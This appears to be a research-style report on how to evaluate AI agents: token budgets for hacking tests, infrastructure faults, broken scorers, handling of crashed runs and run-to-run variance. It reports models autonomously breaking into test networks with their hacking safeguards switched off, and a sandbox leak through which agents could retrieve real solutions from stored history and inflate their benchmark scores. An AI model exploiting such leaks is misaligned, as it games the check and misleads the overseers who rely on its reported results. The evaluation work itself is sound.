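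AISI points out that even a model that stalls with plenty of tokens left may have the hacking skill it needs but be unable to keep a long plan going, which a better scaffold might fix.

These tests are fairly cheap to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs cost about $850. The same number of tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both of which anyone can download.

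### Joint tests with Irregular

In March 2026 the institute and Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, published similar results on shorter tasks. Each organisation used some of its own private tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (cycles of action and result). Earlier models had usually stopped making progress after a while because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. But models released from November 2025 onwards made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed.

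Agents solved about 8% of the institute's roughly 70 tasks (five or six tasks) only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Agents attempted each task only a handful of times, so which tasks fall in this group depends partly on chance. An agent that needed 15 million tokens on one attempt might need 8 million on the next. AISI says its samples are large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

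Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an example of how much this could matter, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next five points would require another 50 million tokens per run, and the five after that another 100 million.

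To choose a token budget, Irregular proposed using the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the agent to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests that testers look for the budget at which the cost per success is lowest.

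That budget is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be far too small for finding out what an agent can do. For the model that goes from 5% to 30%, assume that each run uses its whole budget and that the steady gain per doubling holds at every budget. Successes then begin at about 1 million tokens, and the number of tokens used per success is lowest at a budget of about 2.9 million, where the model succeeds only 8% of the time. Each success takes about 37 million tokens at that budget, compared with 167 million at the larger one. A tester who stopped at 2.9 million would miss most of the model's ability. Tokens per success is also an unstable measure in small samples, because one success in ten attempts gives a figure twice as high as two would.

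The institute's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of Irregular's runs cost up to $20, though a few hard challenges came close to $100. The expense comes from repeating runs, since five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model at the institute's average price.

### Seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens outside hacking. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, using one simple scaffold that summarised long histories. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. This made almost 24,000 runs across 398 tasks. The team also reused the institute's data from 71 short hacking tasks and The Last Ones, which brought the total to 12 models.

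The next table compares the usual budget for each of the five main benchmarks with the larger budget used in the study. Where published tests use a range of budgets, it shows the top of the range. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Usual budget | Study's budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
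| FrontierMath | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 12 points |
| TerminalBench | Carries out tasks on a computer's command line | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions from many fields | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes real software | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
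| HealthBench | Answers medical questions | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks improve little when the budget is raised above its usual level. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro, but on TerminalBench the gain is small mainly because the budget rose by little more than a third. Relative to its size, that increase helped almost as much as the increase on FrontierMath. The gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI compares budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens and reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%.

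A curve counts as flat in the study if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rises at a rate of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the short hacking tasks. All six had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget. Results were mixed on the other three main benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the rest.

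But the standard is so strict that one or two runs can decide the label. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase, so a curve counts as rising if the last doubling adds 0.3 points. Each curve for the hacking tasks rests on 355 runs, so two late successes are enough. Each FrontierMath curve rests on 60 runs, so one is enough. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than the label, since a curve labelled "still rising" can reflect a steep climb or a single lucky run.

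The way runs ended also helps explain the flat curves. The scaffold stopped a run when the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the runs without feedback ended that way, so a higher token limit alone would have changed little. On TerminalBench, more than a third of the unsuccessful runs used up all their tokens. Testers could report the share of failed runs that reached the token limit for any test, since the limit cannot have caused the failures if none of those runs reached it.

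Some choices in the study push scores up. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's answers was correct, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. Feedback also increased the gain from the larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5. Feedback is realistic in hacking tests, because an attacker often finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, but someone using an agent for open-ended research usually has no such check.

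Another weakness is that the FrontierMath score is based on only 12 tasks, so a single task going from never solved to always solved raises it by 8 points.

Other published tests rarely give enough detail for readers to make these checks. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 papers, company reports and leaderboards covering the five main benchmarks. Of these, 69% did not report a token limit and 56% did not report the number of runs per task.

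### Why newer models gained more

Newer models usually gained more from the large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of improvement. "Reach" is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five runs, "reliability" is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and "efficiency" is how few tokens it needs to solve them. They excluded The Last Ones from this analysis because it is a single task.

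Newer models had greater reach on all six remaining benchmarks and greater reliability on five, but greater efficiency on only four. So they did better mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved tasks more consistently, and less because they needed fewer tokens. A small token budget hides much of this progress, since the hard tasks that newer models can solve often need many tokens.

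With five runs per task, however, reach and reliability are hard to tell apart. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs. For a newer model that solves it 50% of the time, the chance is 81%. The task will probably look newly solved, although the older model could already do it occasionally. Some of the measured increase in reach is therefore probably an increase in reliability.

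AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Time horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which it is predicted to succeed with a given probability. The institute mostly uses 80% for hacking tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

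The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at the small budget. If horizons doubled every four months at the small budget, they would double about every two and a half months at 50 million tokens.

The direction of this effect is well supported, but the 14-hour figure is weakly supported. AISI reports that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so the estimate is longer than any task it tested. AISI adds in the same post that without the small budget, success rates are too high for horizons to be calculated. The later estimate depends on a statistical model that accounts for runs cut off by the token limit, but the model cannot make up for the lack of longer tasks.

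Agents are also limited by more than their token budget. The institute found that the number of tokens a task needs grows in proportion to the time a human takes to do it, or somewhat more slowly. If tokens were the only limit, a budget 20 times larger should have let agents do tasks at least 20 times as long, but their estimated horizon grew only sevenfold.

The institute still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to compare models over time, and the limit may work well for that purpose. When it compared downloadable models with those available only through their developers, it gave each model five attempts at 70 tasks under this limit. Repeating the comparison with 50 million tokens and 96 tasks did not change which models matched each other. A low limit can therefore rank models fairly while understating what every model can do.

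### One billion tokens, spent two ways

A tester with one billion tokens for a single task could do 100 runs of 10 million tokens each or 10 runs of 100 million. Doing 100 runs gives a much more precise estimate, but it measures the success rate under a tight limit rather than a generous one.

On The Last Ones, 100 short runs of 10 million tokens each would all have failed. By the usual calculation for zero successes, the tester could then say with 95% confidence that the success rate was below 3%. That would be correct for runs of that length but badly wrong about the newer Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 long runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely (the range is 31% to 83%), but they are enough to show that it can complete the attack.

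In general, let p₁₀ and p₁₀₀ be the true success rates with 10 and 100 million tokens. If the tester wants to know p₁₀₀, the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) of each choice is:

100 short runs: √[(p₁₀₀ − p₁₀)² + p₁₀(1 − p₁₀)/100]

10 long runs: √[p₁₀₀(1 − p₁₀₀)/10]

The first term for the short runs is the bias, which extra runs do not reduce. The table assumes the agent would succeed 60% of the time with 100 million tokens.

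| True success rate with 10 million tokens | Bias of short runs | Typical error, 100 short runs | Typical error, 10 long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 5 points | 15 points |
| 50% | −10 points | 11 points | 15 points |
| 45% | −15 points | 16 points | 15 points |
| 30% | −30 points | 30 points | 15 points |
| 0% | −60 points | 60 points | 15 points |

The short runs are better if the tighter limit lowers the success rate by less than about 15 points; otherwise the long runs are better. The long runs also record when each success came, an advantage the table leaves out, so they give a rough estimate of the success rate at 10 million tokens too. The short runs give no information about what happens beyond that limit. Since a successful run can stop early, ten long runs will often use fewer than a billion tokens.

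The choice becomes harder with many tasks. A billion tokens might be enough for one short run at each of 100 tasks or one long run at each of ten. Ten tasks are a poor sample of a wider population of tasks, however long the runs. The institute's 71 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, could use up to 17.8 billion tokens with a limit of 50 million per attempt, but at most 0.9 billion with a limit of 2.5 million.

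An attacker faces a similar choice between one long attempt and several short ones, and McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on their five main benchmarks. They calculated the chance of at least one success if the agent split the full budget for one run into ten shorter runs. Splitting raised the average score by 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, where an agent can answer quickly and start afresh. It added only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and 6 on TerminalBench. On these three benchmarks, splitting helped only when the total budget was close to the maximum, because each short run needed enough tokens to make progress. Splitting also helped newer models less, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath.

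The Last Ones is an extreme case of the same problem, although the comparison did not include the hacking tasks. If no run of 10 million tokens ever succeeds, ten such runs cannot replace one run of 100 million.

A sensible plan is to start with a few long runs, find the budget at which the curve flattens, and make the remaining runs at that budget. AISI is working on something like this under the name "minimum informative budgets", along with ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. But with only a few long runs, the curve can look flat too soon. If an agent has a 10% chance of a late success in each run, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will include none.

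### Zero Energy and unanimous results

On Zero Energy, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. Both success rates are 100%, so a tight budget cannot have lowered them.

Long attempts were also affordable. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve the network, and that its fastest run cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. At the median price, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000 altogether.

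One success is enough to show that a model can break into this network without human help. Five in a row would give 95% confidence that its success rate is above 50%. At the same confidence level, GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes put its rate at 76% or more, close to the lower bound of 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Because neither model failed, the test cannot show which succeeds more often, but the difference in time and cost suggests that the newer model is considerably better at the task.

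A small sample is also enough to separate both models from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. Even three failures by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been strong evidence of a difference when compared with GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes. If three failures were distributed at random among those 14 runs, the chance that all three would be GPT-5.6 Sol's is 1 in 364. Small samples are a serious problem when testers compare success rates of 30% and 60%, but much less so when one model always succeeds and the other never does.

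The repeated runs do not show what would happen under other conditions. The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not apply to the versions available to the public. The test network was also misconfigured, and repeating runs on the same faulty network cannot average out the effect.

Results also vary from one target to another. GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, yet it never solved Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on challenges involving real software and hardware, the newer model succeeded 63% of the time at the easy level, 30% at medium and 39% at hard, and solved none of the "elite" challenges. These tests differ from Zero Energy in more than difficulty, so the percentages are not directly comparable,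 but they show that a model can succeed every time on one difficult network and still fail often on other tests.

Another 17 successful runs on Zero Energy would cost about $2,900 and raise the lower bound for GPT-6.2 Astra from 78% to 90%. The institute would learn more from a second network, but the first took five months to design, build and secure.

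## Test machines as a source of error: sandboxes, resource limits and broken tasks

An agent's result depends partly on the machines that run the test. A run can fail because its sandbox ran out of memory, a download was slow or the scoring program rejected a correct answer. Faults like these often bias every run of a task in the same direction, so averaging repeated runs does not remove the error.

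### What one run needs

AISI studied 6,390 logs, many longer than 10,000 words, from its short hacking tasks. In each run, the agent worked on a Linux machine inside a sandbox, with a command line, a Python interpreter, two programs for taking compiled software apart and a tool for submitting answers. The run ended when the agent submitted the right answer, used 2.5 million tokens or exceeded the amount of text the model could read at once. Throughout the run, the scaffold needed a working connection to the model, a scorer had to check each answer, and the system had to save every message.

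Other tasks need more equipment. Machine-learning experiments often need graphics processors, and an attack on a company network needs a sandbox with many machines. For agents that operate desktop programs, *cua-speedrun* (2026) uses two sandboxes, one for the agent and one for the desktop, so that the same agent can take several tests.

Any of these parts can fail without any sign of it in the score. AISI found that one of its nine models had refused to attempt the task in at least 30% of its runs, usually by sending an apology through the answer tool. The scorer recorded these refusals as ordinary failures. AISI had run every task ten times, but it found the problem only by examining the logs. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve tasks it had not tried.

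### Hundreds of runs at once

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, reports 384 runs with a limit of eight hours each. Doing them one after another could take 128 days, so testers normally do many at once. Each run in this test gets four or eight processor cores and up to 32 gigabytes of memory, on machines with 96 cores.

Running many agents at once creates problems that a single run would not have. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, 2026) describes two that appeared in the team's logs. The servers that run the model can handle only a limited number of requests and tokens per minute, so when too many agents use them at once, each agent spends part of its time limit waiting for replies and repeating failed requests. Agents on the same machine also share its network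 connection, which slows the software downloads that nearly every task needs.

A token budget allows the same amount of work on fast and slow servers, but a time limit does not. Two testers could use the same model, scaffold and official time limit and still get different scores because one of them ran more tasks at once.

Spreading runs over time protects against temporary faults. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, note that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with 5 to 15 runs per task in staggered batches. Anthropic also let each run use up to three times its guaranteed resources.

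### Terminal-Bench with and without limits

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, each with its own time and memory limits. They ran 13 models five times on every task with the official limits, and five more times without the memory limits or the agents' time limits. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Score with limits | Score without limits | Gain |
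|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | 6.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 points |

All 13 models scored higher without the limits, by an average of 5.6 points. If the limits made no difference, the chance of all 13 scoring higher would be about 1 in 8,000. Six of the models gained less than 5 points, although Gupta and colleagues give the typical gain as 5 to 10. The weakest models gained least, probably because extra time does not help an agent that cannot do the task.

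These gains are large compared with the differences between leading models. With the limits, the top four models scored within 3 points of each other. Removing the limits moved Claude Opus 4.6 from second place to first and GPT-5.2 from ninth to fifth. The 95% intervals are about 4 points either way, so any single change of rank could be due to chance.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the gains to a handful of tasks that repeatedly ran out of time, and they name five. Five of the 89 tasks can add at most 5.6 points to a score, so these five cannot explain most of GPT-5.2's gain.

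The experiment removed the time and memory limits together, so it cannot separate their effects. Buchanan and colleagues lengthened only the time limit, by up to 32 times. Under the official limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than with the benchmark's standard scaffold. The longer limit closed the gap, so the standard scaffold had mostly been slower rather than less capable. In their tests under the official limits, more than half of all failed runs had timed out.

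Whether a limit causes an error depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that would stop an agent after an hour should test it with a one-hour limit. But an attacker can rent a bigger computer or wait longer, so a tight limit makes a dangerous agent look safer than it is.

Chance can move a score by a similar amount. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that single-run scores on a set of software tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Averaging over more runs reduces this error. If Gupta and colleagues had done 50 runs per task instead of five, their intervals would have shrunk from about 4 points either way to 1.3, but the average gap of 5.6 points between the two settings would have remained.

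To keep resource limits from affecting scores, Terminal-Bench used a method from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* for version 4.0 of its benchmark. The team first ran the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then chose limits that did not change the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. However, old scores can no longer be compared with new ones. The benchmark's rules require new runs after a change to the agent's resources or instructions, but only regrading of the saved results after a change to the scorer.

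### Correct answers that fail

More time and memory cannot help an agent when the task is broken. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated checks and attempts to cheat the scorer before its release, but Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair. In 16 of them, the scorer's requirements did not match the instructions. For example, one scorer required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, which the instructions did not mention.

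On the worst-affected task, polyglot-c-py, agents passed 5% of the time before the team corrected the scorer and 80% afterward. Success rates on four other tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. Together, the gains on these five tasks added about 3.4 points to the benchmark's average score.

Some faults raised the agents' scores. On one task, a broken sandbox left the scorer with no correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong answers. The success rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair. Faults that raise a score are easier to miss, because testers have less reason to investigate a success than a surprising failure.

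Twelve tasks broke after the release because they depended on software packages, websites or other outside services that changed. A tester who compares a new model's score with one from six months earlier may therefore be comparing results from two different tests, even if nobody edited the tasks.

The repairs changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 points and their ranks by up to three places, but the overall order stayed much the same.

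Broken tasks are especially misleading when every run fails. Three of the tasks went unsolved in the original version, but agents passed them 7%, 23% and 53% of the time after the repairs. The usual upper bound on the success rate after a series of failures assumes that the scorer would have accepted a correct answer.

Testers can check whether a task still works by running a known correct solution and seeing whether it passes. Buchanan and colleagues made this check part of their method. It is good at finding tasks that have stopped working, but it can miss a scorer that accepts the known solution and rejects other correct ones.

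### Sandboxes that give too much away

A sandbox can also make a task easier than its designers intended. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent receives an old version of a real program and has to make a change that the program's developers made later. Gupta and colleagues found that the public sandboxes still contained the later versions in the program's stored history, so an agent could find the real solution with ordinary commands.

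Removing the later history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points. Some other models' scores hardly changed because those models rarely looked at the history. GPT-5.4's lead over Opus 4.6 grew from 2.5 points to 6, so the leak had also distorted the comparison between models.

Because the original score for Opus 4.6 came from 3,655 runs, its 95% interval was only 1.6 points either way. That interval didn't account for the leak, which had inflated the score by more than four times that amount.

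The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test had a similar problem. EconoTimes reports that a configuration error gave the models access to internal resources outside the intended boundary, though apparently not to login credentials. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its perfect record on the network with this error, so we can't tell from that record how much lower its success rate would be without the extra access.

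The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run, is less affected by this error. If that model had the same access, the access alone was not enough to break into the network. But the successes are weaker evidence that a model could break into the network as designed. The institute did not plant a way in, so it may not have had a known solution to check that the intended version could be solved.

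Five runs on a corrected network would cost about $840, and if all five succeeded, that would be strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds more than half the time without the extra access.

### What to do with a crashed run

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy. If that run is discarded, the 95% lower bound on the model's success rate is 76%, but if it is counted as a failure, the bound falls to 66%. A replacement run would avoid this choice, but the model's median run took 42.6 hours.

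Crashes are a bigger problem for long tasks because there is more time for something to break. If the equipment has a 1% chance of failing in any hour, failures will interrupt about 1% of one-hour runs but 35% of 42.6-hour runs.

Testers handle crashes in different ways. Gupta and colleagues count every crash as a failure, whatever the cause. *Accelerate Bench* discards runs that outside faults interrupted, but scores runs in which the agent used too much memory. *BrainBench* (2026), which tests how well models interpret recordings of brain activity, repeats a run after an outside fault but not after a mistake by the agent. In their analysis of why runs failed, Buchanan and colleagues left out about 27% of all runs because of infrastructure faults.

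Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each. It succeeds on 80% of the 50 short tasks and 20% of the 50 long ones, so its true average is 50%. The machines crash during 20 of the long runs, regardless of how well the agent is doing. On average, the tester sees 40 successes on the short tasks and 6 on the 30 long tasks that finish.

| Treatment of the 20 crashed runs | Successes | Runs in the score | Score |
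|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 46 | 100 | 46% |
| Discard | 46 | 80 | 57.5% |
| Repeat until they finish | 50 | 100 | 50% |

Counting the crashes as failures understates the agent's ability, while discarding them overstates it, because most of the crashed runs would have failed. Repeating the crashed runs gives the right answer in this example, but only because runs that would have succeeded were as likely to crash as runs that would have failed.

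Leaving crashed runs out of the results often biases the measured success rate, because longer runs are more likely to crash. Suppose successful runs take 20 hours, failed runs end after five, and the equipment has a 3% chance of failing in any hour. An agent that would succeed half the time on reliable equipment would then succeed in only 39% of the runs that finish. Repeating the crashed runs would not correct this, because the replacements that were going to succeed would again be more likely to crash.

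Testers can show how much crashes could change a score by calculating it twice, first counting every crash as a failure and then counting every crash as a success. In the 100-task example, this gives a range of 46% to 66%. If crashes remove 27% of the runs, as in the data from Buchanan and colleagues, the range is 27 percentage points wide before the tester allows for chance. The upper end deserves particular attention when testers are judging whether an agent is dangerous, because the agent may have been about to succeed when its machine failed.

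Repeating only some runs introduces another bias. If an agent with a true success rate of 50% fails 50 of 100 runs, and a tester wrongly blames the equipment for 10 of those failures and repeats them, about five will succeed and the score will rise to about 55%. Testers can prevent this by deciding before the test what qualifies as an equipment fault and checking successful runs as carefully as failed ones.

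When a run exceeds its memory limit, it can be hard to tell whether the agent was wasteful or the limit was unreasonable. On some Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, the limits were too tight for the known correct solution or the scorer to run reliably. Buchanan and colleagues raised those limits to at least about 1.5 times what the solution and scorer needed, which makes it fairer to blame the agent when it runs out of memory.

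## Repeating identical runs: 60,000 attempts at software tasks and 52 attempts at one

Two identical runs can end differently even when the machines are reliable and the tasks are sound. To measure how much this affects a benchmark score, Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents through the same 500 software tasks ten times in each of 12 set-ups, 60,000 runs in total.

### Ten passes over 500 tasks

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real program and automated tests check the fix. The team used three models that anyone can download. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model with extra training in programming, and Devstral-2 is a larger programming model. The team ran each model with two scaffolds, its own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym.

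Each combination made ten passes at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. The runs used 25.6 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run.

| Model | Scaffold | Mean score, recommended temperature | Standard deviation | Mean score, temperature zero | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% | 0.7 points | 16.4% | 1.2 points |
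| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 1.4 points | 22.3% | 1.8 points |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% | 1.0 points | 20.4% | 1.0 points |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 1.5 points | 19.2% | 1.5 points |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% | 1.1 points | 63.8% | 1.6 points |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 1.5 points | 35.4% | 1.7 points |

Within each set-up, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

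With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single passes by the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. So a developer who changes an agent, runs the benchmark once and sees a 2-point improvement has very little evidence that the change helped.

The choice of scaffold affected scores much more than chance did. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher with nano-agent than with R2E-Gym. Repeating the benchmark with R2E-Gym alone would not have shown this gap.

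### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

The same input often produces different outputs even at temperature zero, when the output should always be the same. This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

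A model rates the possible next tokens by doing many additions, and servers process many users' requests together in batches. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order of the additions according to the shape of the calculation, which changes with the batch. The same request can therefore get slightly different ratings depending on which other requests are in its batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one ranks first.

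*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these numerical effects on several kinds of processor. They were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent often has to choose between tokens in this middle range, since there is usually more than one sensible way to phrase the next thought.

In the software experiment, setting the temperature to zero delayed the point at which runs diverged but did not prevent them from diverging. With DeepSWE-preview and nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, that point moved from the 9th token to the 32nd.

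In all six comparisons, the standard deviation at temperature zero was at least as large as at the recommended temperature. But ten passes determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, and none of the increases is statistically significant. The experiment shows that temperature zero did not remove the spread, though it is not good evidence that temperature zero increases it.

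Temperature zero also lowered the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, by 11 points with nano-agent and by 15 with R2E-Gym. A tester who chose temperature zero to make that model's results repeatable would have understated its ability, and the results would still have varied from run to run.

### A different word at token 94

Bjarnason and colleagues examined one pair of runs in detail. The task was to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework, that would let programmers loop over the pages of a long list more naturally. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice with nano-agent at temperature zero.

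The first 93 tokens of the agent's reasoning were identical in both runs. At token 94, the agent went on to plan a "search" for the relevant code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file. It found the right file but put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second run, it searched a whole folder, looked at more of the surrounding code, found the right place and solved the task.

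The example shows how a small difference can grow, but it doesn't show that the word at token 94 decided the result. The first run could still have put the code in the right place after its narrower search. Testing the effect of the wording would require restarting many runs from each version and comparing their success rates, which the team does not report doing.

Runs that differ early often still do much the same thing. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes pairs of runs that use the same tools in the same order and differ only in the details they give those tools. The Django runs began this way, using the same search tool to look in different places. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested agents that place medical orders. In three of its four set-ups, repeated runs typically differed from the first action. With one model, different paths always led to different medical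 orders, but with the other they sometimes led to the same ones.

So nearly all long runs will diverge early, including those of an agent that always succeeds. Testers have to compare the results of runs to learn how much those results vary.

### What five tries reveal

DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4% at its recommended temperature. Its pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) was 52.9%, and its pass^5 (five successes in five) was 15.5%. Over five runs, it solved about 16% of the tasks every time, 37% in some runs but not others, and 47% never.

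If the chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 below 1%, so most of the variation came from differences between tasks.

Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent. Its pass@1 was 63.5%, its pass@5 76.2% and its pass^5 49.1%.

The largest gain from retrying was 24.9 points, the gap between pass@1 and pass@5 for Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature zero. The paper's introduction describes this figure as the gap between the best and worst cases, but that gap was 37.4 points for DeepSWE-preview. Retrying did not make up for the worse scaffold, since Devstral-2 solved about 60% of tasks with five tries at each using R2E-Gym and more than that with one try using nano-agent.

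### How many passes a comparison needs

Testers can use the standard deviation between passes to work out how many passes they need to detect an improvement. Suppose two agents each make n passes, and single passes have a standard deviation of s. Each agent's average has a variance of s²/n. The difference between the two averages has twice that variance, so its standard error is s√(2/n).

For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Call this number z_a. For an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference d has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Call this z_b. So:

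d = (z_a + z_b) × s√(2/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

With a standard deviation s of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 passes by each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. A 1-point gain would take 8 passes at the lowest standard deviation in the experiment, 0.7 points, and 51 at the highest, 1.8 points.

Running each of two agents 9 times on each of 500 tasks takes 9,000 runs, which would cost about $17,000 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run. Detecting a 1-point gain would cost about $66,000.

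The formula assumes that the tester knows s. Bjarnason and colleagues use it to calculate that two passes per agent are enough to detect a 5-point gain. But a tester with only two passes per agent has to estimate s from them, and a standard t-test then requires a difference of 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. Two passes are enough only if earlier tests of similar agents have given a reliable value for s.

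More seriously, the formula assumes that only these 500 tasks matter. In Wang's example, one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, another answers 52 correctly, and both give the same answers every time. Each score would vary by about 5 points from one set of 100 questions to another, so the 2-point lead is weak evidence that the second model is better. But by this formula, a single run would be enough to show which model is better, because there is no run-to-run variance.

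Miller's formula also includes the error that comes from the choice of tasks. With the between-task variance of 1/9 from his example, the choice of 500 tasks alone gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Even with unlimited passes, the smallest gain a tester could reliably detect would be 4.2 points.

The omission matters less when the two agents are nearly the same. Wang compared versions of one model during two training runs that began from the same point, also on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from single answers. The fixed-task formula is mostly reliable for a developer testing a small change, but not for someone comparing models from different companies or estimating how capable a model is in general.

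The choice of models and scaffolds also limits the result. None of the three models was among the strongest available, and the best set-up solved 64% of the tasks. An agent that solved 95% would have less room to vary between runs. Scaffolds for very long runs have to shorten or summarise the agent's history. Neither scaffold tested did this, so the result doesn't include any variance from that step.

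### Fifty-two runs at one task

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) instead repeated a single task many times. Agents received a working program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and had to improve its predictions. Each agent could run up to 40 experiments. Its final program then predicted delays for a million flights that the agent had never seen.

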